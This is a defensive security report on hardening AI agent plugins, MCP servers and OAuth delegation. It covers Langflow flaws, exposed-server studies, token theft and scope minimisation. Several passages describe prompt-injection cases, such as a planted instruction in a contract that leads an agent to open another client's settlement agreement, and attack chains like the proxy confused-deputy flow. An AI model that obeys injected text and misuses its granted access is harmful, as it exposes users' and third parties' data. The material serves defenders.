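Delaying updates offers some protection by itself. The official database entry for the malicious Postmark version appeared nine days after the release date given by ThaiCERT, so a company that waited two weeks before accepting any update would have avoided it. But that company would also receive every security fix two weeks late. A sensible compromise is to review security fixes at once and let other updates wait. Waiting works only because somebody else installs the new version early and examines it closely.

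Some staff bypass the approved list, which is its hardest drawback to measure. NIST considers allow lists most practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day. Developers' laptops, where coding agents mostly run, are nearly the opposite, because developers constantly try new tools and often have the rights to install them. If approval takes a month, some will connect the plugin anyway, perhaps through a personal account that the company can't see. The company then knows less about what is running, even though its list looks in order.

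Stricter blocking on managed machines stops some use of unapproved plugins, but a faster approval process probably prevents more. Reviewers could decide within a day on a plugin that only reads public data and keep the full review for plugins that can send mail or change records. They can also suggest the nearest approved plugin when they refuse a request. If the trial period shows thirty people using the same unapproved plugin, its review should go to the front of the queue.

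## Writing plugins and APIs that withstand hostile input

An honest publisher can release a plugin with a flaw that a careful reviewer misses. Developers of plugins and the APIs behind them therefore have to expect hostile requests, even from a well-behaved model working for a legitimate user. An attacker may have written part of the model's context, so the arguments a model passes deserve no more trust than text a stranger typed into a web form.

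OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, a guide for plugin developers, tells them to validate every input on the server, including input from the model. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material from the security-testing software maker PortSwigger, points out that an MCP server on the web accepts requests from any program that can send them. An attacker can therefore call the server directly, without involving a model, and skip every check in the host.

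### One request through a well-built plugin

Suppose a shop's support assistant can issue refunds. A customer reports a broken lamp, and the model requests the refund tool with an order number, an amount and a reason. A well-built plugin then does six things:

1. It authenticates the caller. It takes the customer's identity from the verified credential and ignores any customer number the model supplies.
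2. It checks the arguments against a strict schema, a machine-readable definition of what each one may contain. The order number has eight digits, the amount is a positive sum, and the reason is one of four codes. The plugin refuses missing, extra or oversized fields.
3. It checks the arguments against the context. The order must belong to this customer, and the refund can't exceed what the customer paid, less any earlier refunds.
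4. It runs a fixed operation. The arguments fill in values but can't change what the code does.
5. It trims the output to the amount and the expected date, and leaves out the rest of the payment record.
6. It records the caller, the tool, the arguments and the outcome.

Developers most easily forget the third step, because a request to refund €900 for a €40 lamp fits the schema. The NSA asks for checks against schemas, expected ranges and the intended context. Its example is a mathematics tool that receives sums that look valid, while a separate "context" parameter makes the tool read or write files.

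When a tool must accept free text, OWASP recommends a second layer that parses the text into calls with typed arguments and validates them. If parsing fails, rejecting the text is safer than repairing it, because a repair can turn harmless text into a working attack.

### An order lookup in three versions

Choosing which arguments to accept matters more than checking them. Suppose the shop's database has 40 tables and 50,000 customers, and the assistant needs to tell customers where their parcels are.

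| Version | What the model supplies | What an attacker can attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw query | A complete database query | Read, change or delete anything the plugin's database account can reach |
| Table and filter | A table name and a condition | Read any table, and slip extra commands into the condition |
| My order status | Nothing | Read the status of the logged-in customer's own orders |

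If a tool accepts raw queries, an attacker doesn't need to find a flaw, because the tool is designed to run any query. A read-only database account would prevent changes, but the attacker could still read all 50,000 customers' records. The developer could try to block dangerous queries, but would have to anticipate every way of writing one.

The second version is often no safer. OWASP lists filters of this kind as a separate flaw because plugins tend to paste the condition into a longer query, where part of it can run as a command. A developer can prevent this injection by splitting the condition into a column, a comparison and a value, choosing the column from a fixed list, and sending the value to the database separately. However, an attacker can still submit a valid request for every row of the customer table.

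The third version takes the customer's identity from the login and runs one query that the developer wrote in advance. Because it takes no arguments, the model can't pass it a database command, another table's name or another customer's number. This eliminates three classes of flaw, and the developer has no validation code to get wrong. If the tool later needs an order number, the developer will have to restore the ownership check.

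The narrow tool can't handle a question such as "Which of my orders included the blue lamp?", so the developer has to add another tool for it. This is usually worthwhile, because two narrow tools expose far less functionality than one general tool. If an analyst's agent needs to write its own queries, the owner can point it at a separate, read-only copy of the database that contains only the rows and columns the analyst may see.

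### Common flaws and why their fixes fail

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Command or query injection | Part of an argument runs as an instruction | Pass values separately from the command; pick names from a fixed list |
| Path traversal | A file name leads outside the permitted folder | Refuse any final path outside the folder, or accept only file IDs |
| Server-side request forgery | The server fetches an internal address that the attacker couldn't reach | Write the destination into the code, or permit only listed hosts |
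| Unsafe deserialisation | The plugin rebuilds program objects from incoming data, which makes it run code | Accept plain data only, and check it against a schema |
| Missing authentication | The plugin acts for anyone who can reach it | Require a credential for every function by default |
| Leaking results or errors | A reply contains keys, internal details or other people's data | Return only chosen fields, and keep error details in the log |

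Developers have known these fixes for years, but often apply them incompletely. Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, provides many examples because IBM, which handles its vulnerability reports, published a series of bulletins in 2026.

Several of the flaws came from block lists, which permit anything they don't forbid. IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, from 31 July, describes seven flaws. One came from an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, and another from a filter that missed some dangerous container startup options, which could expose files on the host machine. Two weeks earlier, IBM had disclosed that attackers without an account could run code on a server because a block list omitted several components that execute code. When an allow list is incomplete, legitimate requests fail and users report the problem.

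A check can also fail because it runs too early or covers too little. Another of the July flaws let a logged-in user read files anywhere on the server by disguising the file path with encoded characters. These included other users' documents and the secret Langflow uses to sign login tokens. A plugin therefore has to decode a name before checking it. In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* described a path check that covered one argument while the attacker's text entered the path through another. Checking the finished path just before opening the file covers both cases.

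The same bulletin describes a gap in Langflow's protection against server-side request forgery. Langflow checked addresses that users gave to its connectors, but the code that contacts model providers never called the check. A logged-in user could make Langflow send requests to internal services, including the cloud metadata service, which can supply credentials to programs running on the machine. A weather plugin avoids this problem if the provider's address is fixed in its code. A tool that fetches any page a user names has to check the IP address behind the domain name, because an ordinary-looking name can point to an internal machine. It then has to connect to that same address and repeat the check after every redirect. The NSA also recommends a filtering proxy for outgoing connections, which still works when a developer forgets a check.

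MCP messages use JSON, a plain data format, so deserialisation is dangerous mainly when a plugin passes part of a message to a more powerful deserialiser. Loading a file in Python's "pickle" format, for example, can run code. The NSA warns that MCP leaves each developer to validate structured data.

Developers also need to check what plugins and APIs return. In June, IBM's *Unauthenticated Access to Private Flow Build Events and Cancellation in Langflow OSS* disclosed that people could watch other users' jobs as they ran, without logging in. The stream exposed prompts, model responses, API keys, internal documents and error traces that revealed the server's folder layout. A login check would have blocked this access, and removing the keys from the stream would have hidden them even from permitted users. An error message for a model should say what to correct, such as "the order number must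 have eight digits", and leave out the failed query.

### Rate limits and safe repetition

An agent in a loop can send hundreds of requests in the time a person sends one. According to the NSA, attackers can also exhaust a server with legitimate but very complex tasks, which are hard to distinguish from heavy use. The plugin therefore needs to limit the size of each request, the time it may take and the number of records it may return, as well as the number of calls. A refund tool also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

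Rate limits slow an attack but don't remove the flaw behind it. If the order tool accepted any eight-digit number and skipped the ownership check, an attacker sending ten requests a second could try all 100 million numbers in about 116 days. At ten requests a minute, the same search would take 19 years. But order numbers usually run in sequence, so an attacker who has one can find others in the first few tries, whatever the limit.

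Repeated requests can do harm even without an attacker. Suppose the shop's payment service issues a €20 partial refund, but the reply gets lost. The agent's request times out, so it tries again, and the customer receives €40. A well-designed operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency.

The usual way to prevent duplicate refunds is to give each intended refund a unique identifier. The plugin saves the identifier with the result, and if the same identifier arrives again, the plugin returns the saved result without paying again. The host should create the identifier, because a model might generate a new one when it retries. The plugin also has to reserve the identifier before it pays, or two copies of a request arriving together could both be paid.

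### Langflow's automatic login

The most serious Langflow flaws of 2026 started with an automatic login, a convenience for developers working alone that was on by default. It signed people in to a superuser account, which has full control, without asking for a password. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), IBM disclosed in July that this login gave long-lived superuser tokens to anyone who could reach the server over the network. Intruder advised users to install version 1.10.1 or switch the login off.

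Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the early fixes shortened the tokens' lifetime but still issued them to strangers. In August, IBM disclosed another flaw that an earlier fix had left in place, which gave access to the same account. Langflow's list of settings that require a key omitted the default, "no authentication", so some MCP connections treated unknown callers as the superuser.

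On 28 October, IBM disclosed four more flaws in Langflow. Two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could be exploited without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that one lets attackers bypass authentication and the other lets them run code. Every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 is affected, and only 1.13.0 has the fix. Version 1.12.8 came out on the same day as 1.13.0, so a team that installed the newest update in the 1.12 series was still vulnerable.

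Trent describes how the two flaws combine. A superuser can use Langflow's MCP tools to build workflows, and workflows can contain custom code that the server runs. Langflow runs this code by design, so the login was the main barrier to a stranger running code on the server.

By 30 October, the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities included six other Langflow flaws, but neither of these two. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, had reported attacks on another flaw that could be exploited without logging in. IBM offers no workaround for the October flaws and doesn't say in its bulletin whether switching off automatic login protects an older server.

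Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default, after months of patches meant to make the function safer while it stayed on. Least functionality would have required it to be off by default from the start, since a shared server doesn't need a login without a password.

### MCP Inspector

The flaw in MCP Inspector, the testing program that let attackers run code on developers' machines, also came from missing authentication. The NSA attributes it to unverified input, but the original advisory, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre reproduces in CIRCL's *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025), is more precise. The program has a client, which the developer uses, and a proxy, which starts MCP servers. The proxy didn't authenticate the client, so it would run commands for anyone who could send it a request. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) records a severity of 9.4 out of 10.

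The fix depends on the cause. The proxy exists to start programs, so stricter checks on its input would still have let strangers start some of them. Developers may leave out a login because a tool runs only on their own machine, but a web page open in a browser on that machine can sometimes send requests to local programs.

### How common vulnerable and exposed servers are

Published estimates of the share of risky MCP servers range from under a tenth to nearly all. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) describes a July 2026 study of 64,611 servers in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% as risky. The researchers concluded that the scanners' signals were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

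*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives the most useful estimate for flaws in code because it measured its scanner's mistakes. The study covered all 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and obtained source code for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched the code for 31 suspicious patterns, and Kraishan checked 294 of its alarms by hand. The scanner flagged high-severity problems in 11.1% of servers, which fell to about 7.6% after correction for false alarms.

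The correction matters most for command injection, where only 7 of the 42 checked alarms were real. For servers that accept network requests without authentication, 30 of 42 were real. This lack of authentication was the most common serious problem, with alarms on 9.57% of servers, or about 6.8% after the same correction. One person did all the checking, and the figures exclude servers whose code wasn't available. Kraishan also found that a project's popularity on GitHub is a poor indicator of its safety.

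Studies of running servers find open access far more often, partly because they leave out plugins that run only on a user's own machine.

| Study | Which servers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) | 7,973 live remote servers that answered MCP requests | 40.55% offered tools with no authentication |
| Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design* | 414 tested out of 640 confirmed, from eleven sources including plugin directories, code sites and internet scans | 68 reportable flaws; 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth |

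OAuth is a standard way for a user to give an application limited access to an account. Padilla's 91.8% may include servers that require an API key instead, so it doesn't show how many were open to anyone. In the larger study, about 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but 29% of all servers used keys or fixed tokens. A server doesn't always need a login, for example if it only provides a public timetable. In a random selection of open servers, the larger study reported one that exposed real sensitive data.

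Padilla tested the servers with live requests, which gives firmer evidence than looking for patterns in code. The flaws included query injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery. Padilla found 68 flaws among 414 servers, but one server can have several, so the share of vulnerable servers could be lower than 16%. The sample is also small compared with the more than 21,000 reachable MCP endpoints that Censys, a company that scans the internet, had detected by May 2026. Of the servers confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla sees this as a sign of deployment without security review, but the servers could also have been short-lived experiments with nothing valuable behind them.

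Censys counted 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*). Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, a program that automates workflows and stores credentials for the services it connects. Of the n8n servers whose version Censys could read, 76% ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Censys cautions that exposure alone doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable.

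Counts of published vulnerabilities are better at showing which flaws occur than how often, because they include only flaws that somebody looked for and reported. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and confirmed only 24 as MCP vulnerabilities, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. Most of the 24 were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched public vulnerability records and 100 GitHub projects, favouring popular ones, and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

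### Where the published advice differs

OWASP, OpenAI and PortSwigger all treat input to a plugin as hostile, but OWASP and OpenAI disagree about when the user should confirm an action. OWASP's older plugin guidance calls for confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin, while OpenAI asks for it only for irreversible operations. OpenAI's narrower rule is probably safer in practice, because people who see fewer requests are more likely to read them.

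OpenAI also suggests writing tool descriptions that discourage misuse, such as telling the model not to use a tool to delete records. This may help with a model that follows instructions, but an attacker who calls the server directly can ignore the description. PortSwigger warns that hiding a tool from some users has the same weakness if the server still runs the tool when those users call it.

Logging is another point of disagreement. The NSA wants the exact parameters of every call logged, because investigators need them after an attack. OpenAI tells developers to remove personal information first and to avoid storing raw prompts, since a log full of private text is worth stealing. Narrow tools reduce this conflict, because an investigator can learn a lot from an order number and an amount, which reveal little about the customer.

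### Is this just ordinary application security?

Flaws in a plugin's code are of familiar kinds. PortSwigger says that an MCP server is subject to the same vulnerabilities as any other API, and the Langflow flaws fall into categories that are older than language models. Developers therefore already have good fixes and testing tools for them.

Ordinary security measures are less effective when an attacker's request arrives through an honest user's own session. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a bank. The bank can block such requests by putting a secret value in its own pages and refusing any request without it. A plugin can't use this defense against prompt injection, because legitimate and hostile requests come from the same model, through the same host, with the same credential.

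Results are also harder to make safe, because a model may follow text that it should only read. Even the narrowest order tool could pass on an attack if its reply included a delivery note written by someone else. The NSA suggests scanning outputs for forbidden keywords, but an attacker can avoid those words by rewording. If the tool can return only one of a few fixed values, such as "shipped" or "delayed", the attacker can't insert any text.

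Many tools can't be that narrow. A plugin that sends email can check the recipient against an address book and limit the length of the message, but schema validation can't determine whether the user wanted to share the message's contents.

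## Identity, permissions and access tokens

A plugin with flawless code can still expose everything its credential gives access to. Whoever connects the plugin therefore has to decide whose permissions its calls will use and which of those permissions it will have.

### Whose authority a call uses

Suppose a law firm keeps 60,000 documents and gives an AI agent a plugin that reads them. Maria, a solicitor at the firm, is allowed to open 3,000 of them. The plugin could use Maria's permissions, an identity the firm has created for the agent, or a service account that several programs share.

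| Authority | What a hostile instruction can reach in Maria's session | Whom the document service records |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's | The 3,000 documents Maria can open | Maria, acting through the assistant |
| The agent's own | The 400 policy documents the firm has granted to the agent | The agent |
| Shared service account | All 60,000, unless the plugin adds its own check | An account that several programs use |

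A plugin that acts with Maria's authority can't show her anything she couldn't open herself. But when it is asked to summarise one contract, it can also access the 2,999 other documents she can open.

Giving the agent its own identity exposes less in this case, and it suits jobs that nobody in particular requested, such as a nightly index. But anyone who can talk to the agent, including a trainee with no right to its 400 documents, can then read them through it. This makes the agent a confused deputy even without prompt injection.

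The shared account is the easiest of the three to set up, but it is also the worst. On every request, the plugin's own code has to check what the person asking is allowed to see, so one forgotten check exposes the whole archive.

MCP's first authorisation rules similarly recommended using the user's authority when an agent acts for a person, and the application's own when it doesn't, as when an agent checks a shop's stock (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Neither kind of authority fits agents perfectly. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* points out that service accounts suit long-lived software such as a payroll system and often have lasting keys with broad permissions, while an agent may exist for a single task.

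People can also easily mistake what a credential proves. As Surapani and colleagues explain, an API key proves only that the caller has the key. A login assertion proves who the user is, but not that the user permitted this action. A workload identity, which a cloud platform gives to a running program, proves which program is calling, but not on whose behalf. They recommend combining several credentials. If the document service requires both the agent's identity and a token from the user, and the user may open 250 of the agent's 400 documents, the plugin can reach only those 250.

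### An OAuth authorisation, step by step

With OAuth, Maria can connect the assistant without giving it her password. An authorisation server, which may belong to the firm or to the document service, handles the login and issues access tokens, the strings that a program presents with its requests. Each token carries a scope, a named set of permissions such as "files:read". Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), connecting to a protected MCP server goes like this:

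1. The host's client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses, tells the client where to find the authorisation server, and should name the scope it needs.
2. The client creates a random secret and keeps it. It opens Maria's browser at the authorisation server and sends a scrambled form of the secret, the scope it wants and the address of the MCP server that will receive the token.
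3. Maria logs in and sees a consent screen that lists what the assistant is asking for. She agrees.
4. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the client with a short-lived code. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, so a thief who has intercepted only the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is genuine and current, that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scope covers the request.
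6. When the token expires, the client may use a refresh token, a second and longer-lived credential, to get a new one without asking Maria again.
7. Access ends when Maria or an administrator revokes it, or when the refresh token lapses.

Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Many services check only a token's signature and don't contact the authorisation server, so a revoked token can keep working until it expires. If tokens expire after an hour, a thief can use a stolen one for at most an hour. A stolen refresh token is worse, because the thief can keep using it to get new access tokens. For clients that can't store a secret securely, such as a program on a laptop, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token whenever the client uses it. If an old refresh token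 is used again, somebody has probably copied it.

### Scopes broader than the task

If the server doesn't name a scope in step 1, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback because a general-purpose client doesn't know enough about each service to choose, and the user can decide on the consent screen. Relying on the user is optimistic, since the same guidance warns that users abandon consent screens with too many scopes, and those who continue may simply click "agree".

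Incremental consent fixes this. The server advertises only a small set of low-risk scopes, and the assistant starts with permission to read. If Maria later asks it to save a summary, the server returns an "insufficient scope" error that identifies the missing permission. The client then shows her the consent screen for that permission alone, at a point when she has a reason to grant it.

But permissions gained this way tend to accumulate. Under the protocol, a client that requests authorisation again should include the scopes it already had, so that it keeps the access it still needs. No step in the flow removes the writing scope once the summary is saved. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access that remains after an agent has used it, distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal throughout a grant's life. A host can get closer to minimal privileges by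 starting a new authorisation for each task and discarding the token at the end, although this means more consent screens.

### A server that passes tokens on

The MCP server in Maria's case has to call the document service's API, and the easiest way is to forward the token it received from her client. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough.

The harm comes from services accepting tokens issued for other services. If the document API accepts a token issued for the MCP server, a client can call the API directly and bypass the server's rate limits and checks. An attacker who steals a token from one weak service can try it on the others. The logs also become misleading, because the API may record a caller other than the server that forwarded the request.

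Each token specifies its intended recipient, or audience, and every service rejects tokens meant for another. The MCP server then obtains a separate token for the document API. It can do this through token exchange, by sending Maria's token to an authorisation server and receiving a new one for the document API. The new token can record both Maria and the MCP server acting for her. If the authorisation server ignores the client's request to specify a recipient, the MCP server has no audience to check, so the protection depends on a component that MCP's developers don't control.

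### The confused deputy at a shared proxy

Many MCP servers are proxies: they connect any number of clients to one outside service. The trouble starts when the proxy uses a single fixed identity with that service for all of them. According to Model Context Protocol, an attack needs four conditions:

- The proxy has one fixed client identity at the outside service.
- New clients can register themselves with the proxy automatically.
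- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent and skips the consent screen from then on.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each client.

Suppose Maria has already connected her assistant through such a proxy, so her browser holds the cookie. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, giving their own website as the return address, and sends Maria a link. When she clicks it, the outside service skips the consent screen because it recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie. It sends its code to the proxy, which then issues its own code and sends that to the attacker's website, the return address on file. The attacker swaps the proxy's code for a token and can use the outside service as Maria.

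The outside service correctly treated the proxy as approved by Maria, but she had never approved this client, and only the proxy could have detected that. The random secret from the OAuth steps doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the request and holds the secret.

The proxy therefore has to show its own consent page before sending anyone to the outside service. The page has to name the client, the permissions and the return address. The proxy has to store approvals separately for each client and accept only a return address that exactly matches the registered one. Disabling automatic registration would also block this route, but it would make new clients harder to connect.

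### Long-lived tokens in plugin settings, and the Drift theft

MCP's authorisation rules cover servers that clients reach over the web. A server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from its environment, which often means an API key in a settings file. Such a key may never expire, and any program running under the same account can usually read it. The infected Postman package stole tokens from users' own machines.

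It is better to give each plugin its own key with only the rights it needs, to keep secrets in a secret store instead of a settings file, and to use short-lived tokens that the host obtains when the plugin starts. The credential should stay out of the model's context, since anything there can end up in an email or a web request.

A vendor that stores tokens for many customers is a much more valuable target. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Mandiant,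 which investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, and later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens there. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

The attackers had stolen tokens, so they didn't need to mislead a model or guess a password. Extra login checks at the customers made no difference, because a token stands in for a login that has already happened. Restricting each token to a named service wouldn't have helped, since the attackers used the tokens at the service they were meant for. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss, as a website chat agent has little need to export years of support cases. Tokens that work only with a key held on Drift's servers would have been harder to use elsewhere, unless the attackers could take the key as well. The stolen text also contained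 more credentials. Cloudflare, one of the customers, found 104 of its own API tokens in the support cases that the attackers had copied.

### Delegation to a sub-agent

A sub-agent should receive only the permissions that its parent holds and its subtask needs. Narrowing authority in this way at every handover is called attenuation. The easiest design instead gives a sub-agent its parent's credential, so one that only has to summarise a contract can also edit and send it.

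Surapani and colleagues describe tokens that support this, such as macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions. Before passing a macaroon on, the parent can set a time limit, restrict access to a single folder or cap the number of uses. However, the service must be able to interpret these restrictions, and the newer designs for agents are early proposals without a common vocabulary.

Somebody also has to decide how much authority the subtask needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents in which the parent agent requests specific permissions for each sub-agent it starts. A parent that has read hostile text could ask for too much. CapScope therefore sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool results, and a sub-agent's authority must fall within that limit. An attacker's text can still influence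 how the parent divides up the authority, but it can't raise the limit.

A limit on permissions set in advance is hard to apply when a task creates new resources. If an agent opens a cloud account or creates a shared folder partway through a task, no earlier permission covers it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats authorization to use the new resource as a separate decision, made when a permitted call returns that resource.

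### How MCP's rules changed

The first version of MCP, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorisation rules and left clients and servers to negotiate their own (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*, 2024). The revision of 26 March 2025 added an optional framework based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, changelog, 2025). In the framework's example flow, the MCP server issued tokens as well as accepting them, which gave plugin developers difficult security software to write.

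The revision of 18 June 2025 moved away from that. In Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), MCP servers become "resource servers" that accept tokens and point clients to a separate authorisation server. The revision also required clients to name the recipient of each token, so that a malicious server couldn't obtain one that worked at other services. The revision of 25 November 2025 added incremental consent, according to its changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025). It also recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, using a web address where the developer publishes a description of the client.

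Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the latest revision of MCP, whose main authorisation change addresses mix-up attacks. A client may use dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client send it an authorisation code issued by a legitimate server. The client must now record which server it expects a reply from and compare that with the server named in the reply. This check doesn't protect legitimate servers that omit their names, and for now the specification only recommends including them.

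Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also bars clients from reusing one authorisation server's credentials at another, and deprecates automatic registration in favour of the web-address method. But with this method, a program on Maria's laptop can claim a well-known client's web address, and the authorisation server can't tell which local program will receive the authorisation code.

MCP now sets firm rules for developers who support authorisation over the web. Clients must name the token's recipient, use a random secret and check the issuer's name when it is present. Servers must refuse tokens meant for other recipients and must not forward the tokens they receive. Short token lives and minimal scopes are only recommended. Implementers decide whether to require authorisation, what each scope permits and how the authorisation server works internally.

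The NSA published its criticisms in May 2026, and the revision answers only some of them.

| NSA criticism | After the July revision |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional | Unchanged |
| The protocol doesn't tie sessions to an identity | Partly answered: it has no sessions, and with authorisation on, every request carries a token |
| No rules for refreshing, revoking or reusing tokens | Partly answered: it explains how to request refresh tokens and requires replacement for some clients, but sets no maximum life |
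| No way to exchange role-based permissions | Unanswered: a server can name the scopes it needs, but not roles |
| Connected servers can change their capabilities without approval | Unanswered: no new duty to ask the user again |
| Audit requirements left to implementers | Mostly unanswered: it standardises identifiers that link log entries across systems, but doesn't require logs |

With sessions removed, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back. If the server accepts that identifier from anybody, an attacker who guesses or steals it can still use another person's basket. The Model Context Protocol forbids treating the identifier as proof of identity and recommends tying it to the user identified in the verified token.

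Descope, which sells login and authorisation software, judged that authorisation changed little in July and that the additions formalise what mature servers already did. That seems fair, but servers run by careless operators are the harder problem, because those operators can ignore optional rules.

### Three designs for delegating authority

Tokens can travel through a system in different ways, and Surapani and colleagues compare three designs.

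| Design | How Maria's request reaches the documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-mediated | The agent holds a token and presents it to the tool server | Hostile text can direct whatever the token permits |
| Owner-mediated | Maria or a policy approves the access when the agent needs it | People tire of approving |
| Server-mediated | The document service or a gateway checks both the agent and Maria at each access | Agents, login systems and services need shared standards |

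A narrative review of 89 sources suggests matching the design to the risk, with a narrow token and a log for low-risk reads, a server-side check for medium-risk operations, and fresh human approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This is sensible, but a narrative review is weak evidence for it, and no experiment compares the three designs on the same tasks.

According to the review, the cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all give an agent an identity and restrict the kinds of tools or services it uses, but none of them ties a call to the task that justifies it. A token's lifetime isn't tied to the task either, so the token may expire in the middle of the task or remain valid after it ends.

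### MiniScope: working out the smallest set of permissions

Choosing scopes by hand is hard because services define them in confusing ways. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) automates the choice with software that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The software holds the real credentials, and the agent gets only a session token. The agent submits a plan of the API calls it wants to make, MiniScope calculates the least access that covers them, and the user approves any new permissions for one use, for the session or permanently. MiniScope then checks each call against the approved permissions and attaches the real credential if the call passes.

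To find the least access, it first lists the API methods that each scope permits. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, the smaller scope sits below the larger in a hierarchy. It then solves an optimisation problem:

minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and a scope's cost is the number of methods it permits. For each call in the plan, the solver must select at least one scope that covers it.

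Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than choosing scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan calls "list" and "get". One scope permits "list" and four other methods, another permits "get" and four different ones, and a third permits both calls and four others. Choosing call by call selects the first two scopes, which together permit 10 methods. The solver selects the third, which permits 6. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods are available through more than one path in the hierarchy.

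MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time in tests on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When language models chose the scopes instead, leading commercial models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. Errors increased with the complexity of a service's scopes and the number of applications in a task.

They also ran the solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time and found six that requested more access than their tools needed.

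| Connector | Methods its permissions allowed | Methods under the minimal permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors were presented as read-only, but their permissions also covered changing and deleting emails and events. Even the minimal set of permissions for Gmail allowed 32 methods, because a connector can't request permissions narrower than Google's scopes.

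User approvals may be MiniScope's weak point. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. If a hostile email makes the agent plan a deletion, MiniScope will prompt the user for permission to delete, and the defence then depends on the user noticing that they never wanted anything deleted. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and confirmations, but not how many attacks succeed.

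A task may also have more than one minimal scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its best answer is the only one. For example, two scopes may each cover the task, but one also permits reading contacts and the other also permits deleting drafts. Neither contains the other, so the choice depends on how permissions are weighted. MiniScope's standard rule counts methods, so deleting a mailbox has the same weight as reading a label, though developers can substitute their own weights.

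### Harm inside the permitted scope

Suppose every measure so far works. Maria's token is short-lived, names the right server and permits only reading files. She asks for a summary of one contract, which contains a planted instruction to open a different client's settlement agreement. The agent requests the agreement, and every check passes because "files:read" covers both documents. MiniScope explicitly leaves this kind of attack out of scope.

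*Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces the problem to the token's scope, which permits an operation, such as reading or sending, but doesn't specify the file, recipient or amount that the user's task implies. The service therefore can't distinguish an action the user wanted from an unwanted one made with the same token.

OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension lets a client ask for permission to do something specific, such as make one payment of a stated amount, but software still has to derive those details from what the user typed. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that turns the user's request into signed descriptions of the particular operations it implies. In tests on AgentDojo and a separate agent deployment, PAuth admitted every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call.

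The perfect score was on tasks whose details the software could work out from the request. Surapani and colleagues object that it can be unclear how to divide a request into operations, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Few developers have reached the stage where these problems arise. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but don't by default check whether each call is authorised.

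## Checking tool calls while the agent runs

Maria's assistant could open the wrong client's settlement agreement because its token let it read files in general. Similarly, a payment tool that can pay a printing company can also pay a thief. A shorter tool list or a narrower token can't remove this risk without also blocking the task, so the system has to compare each call with what the user wanted.

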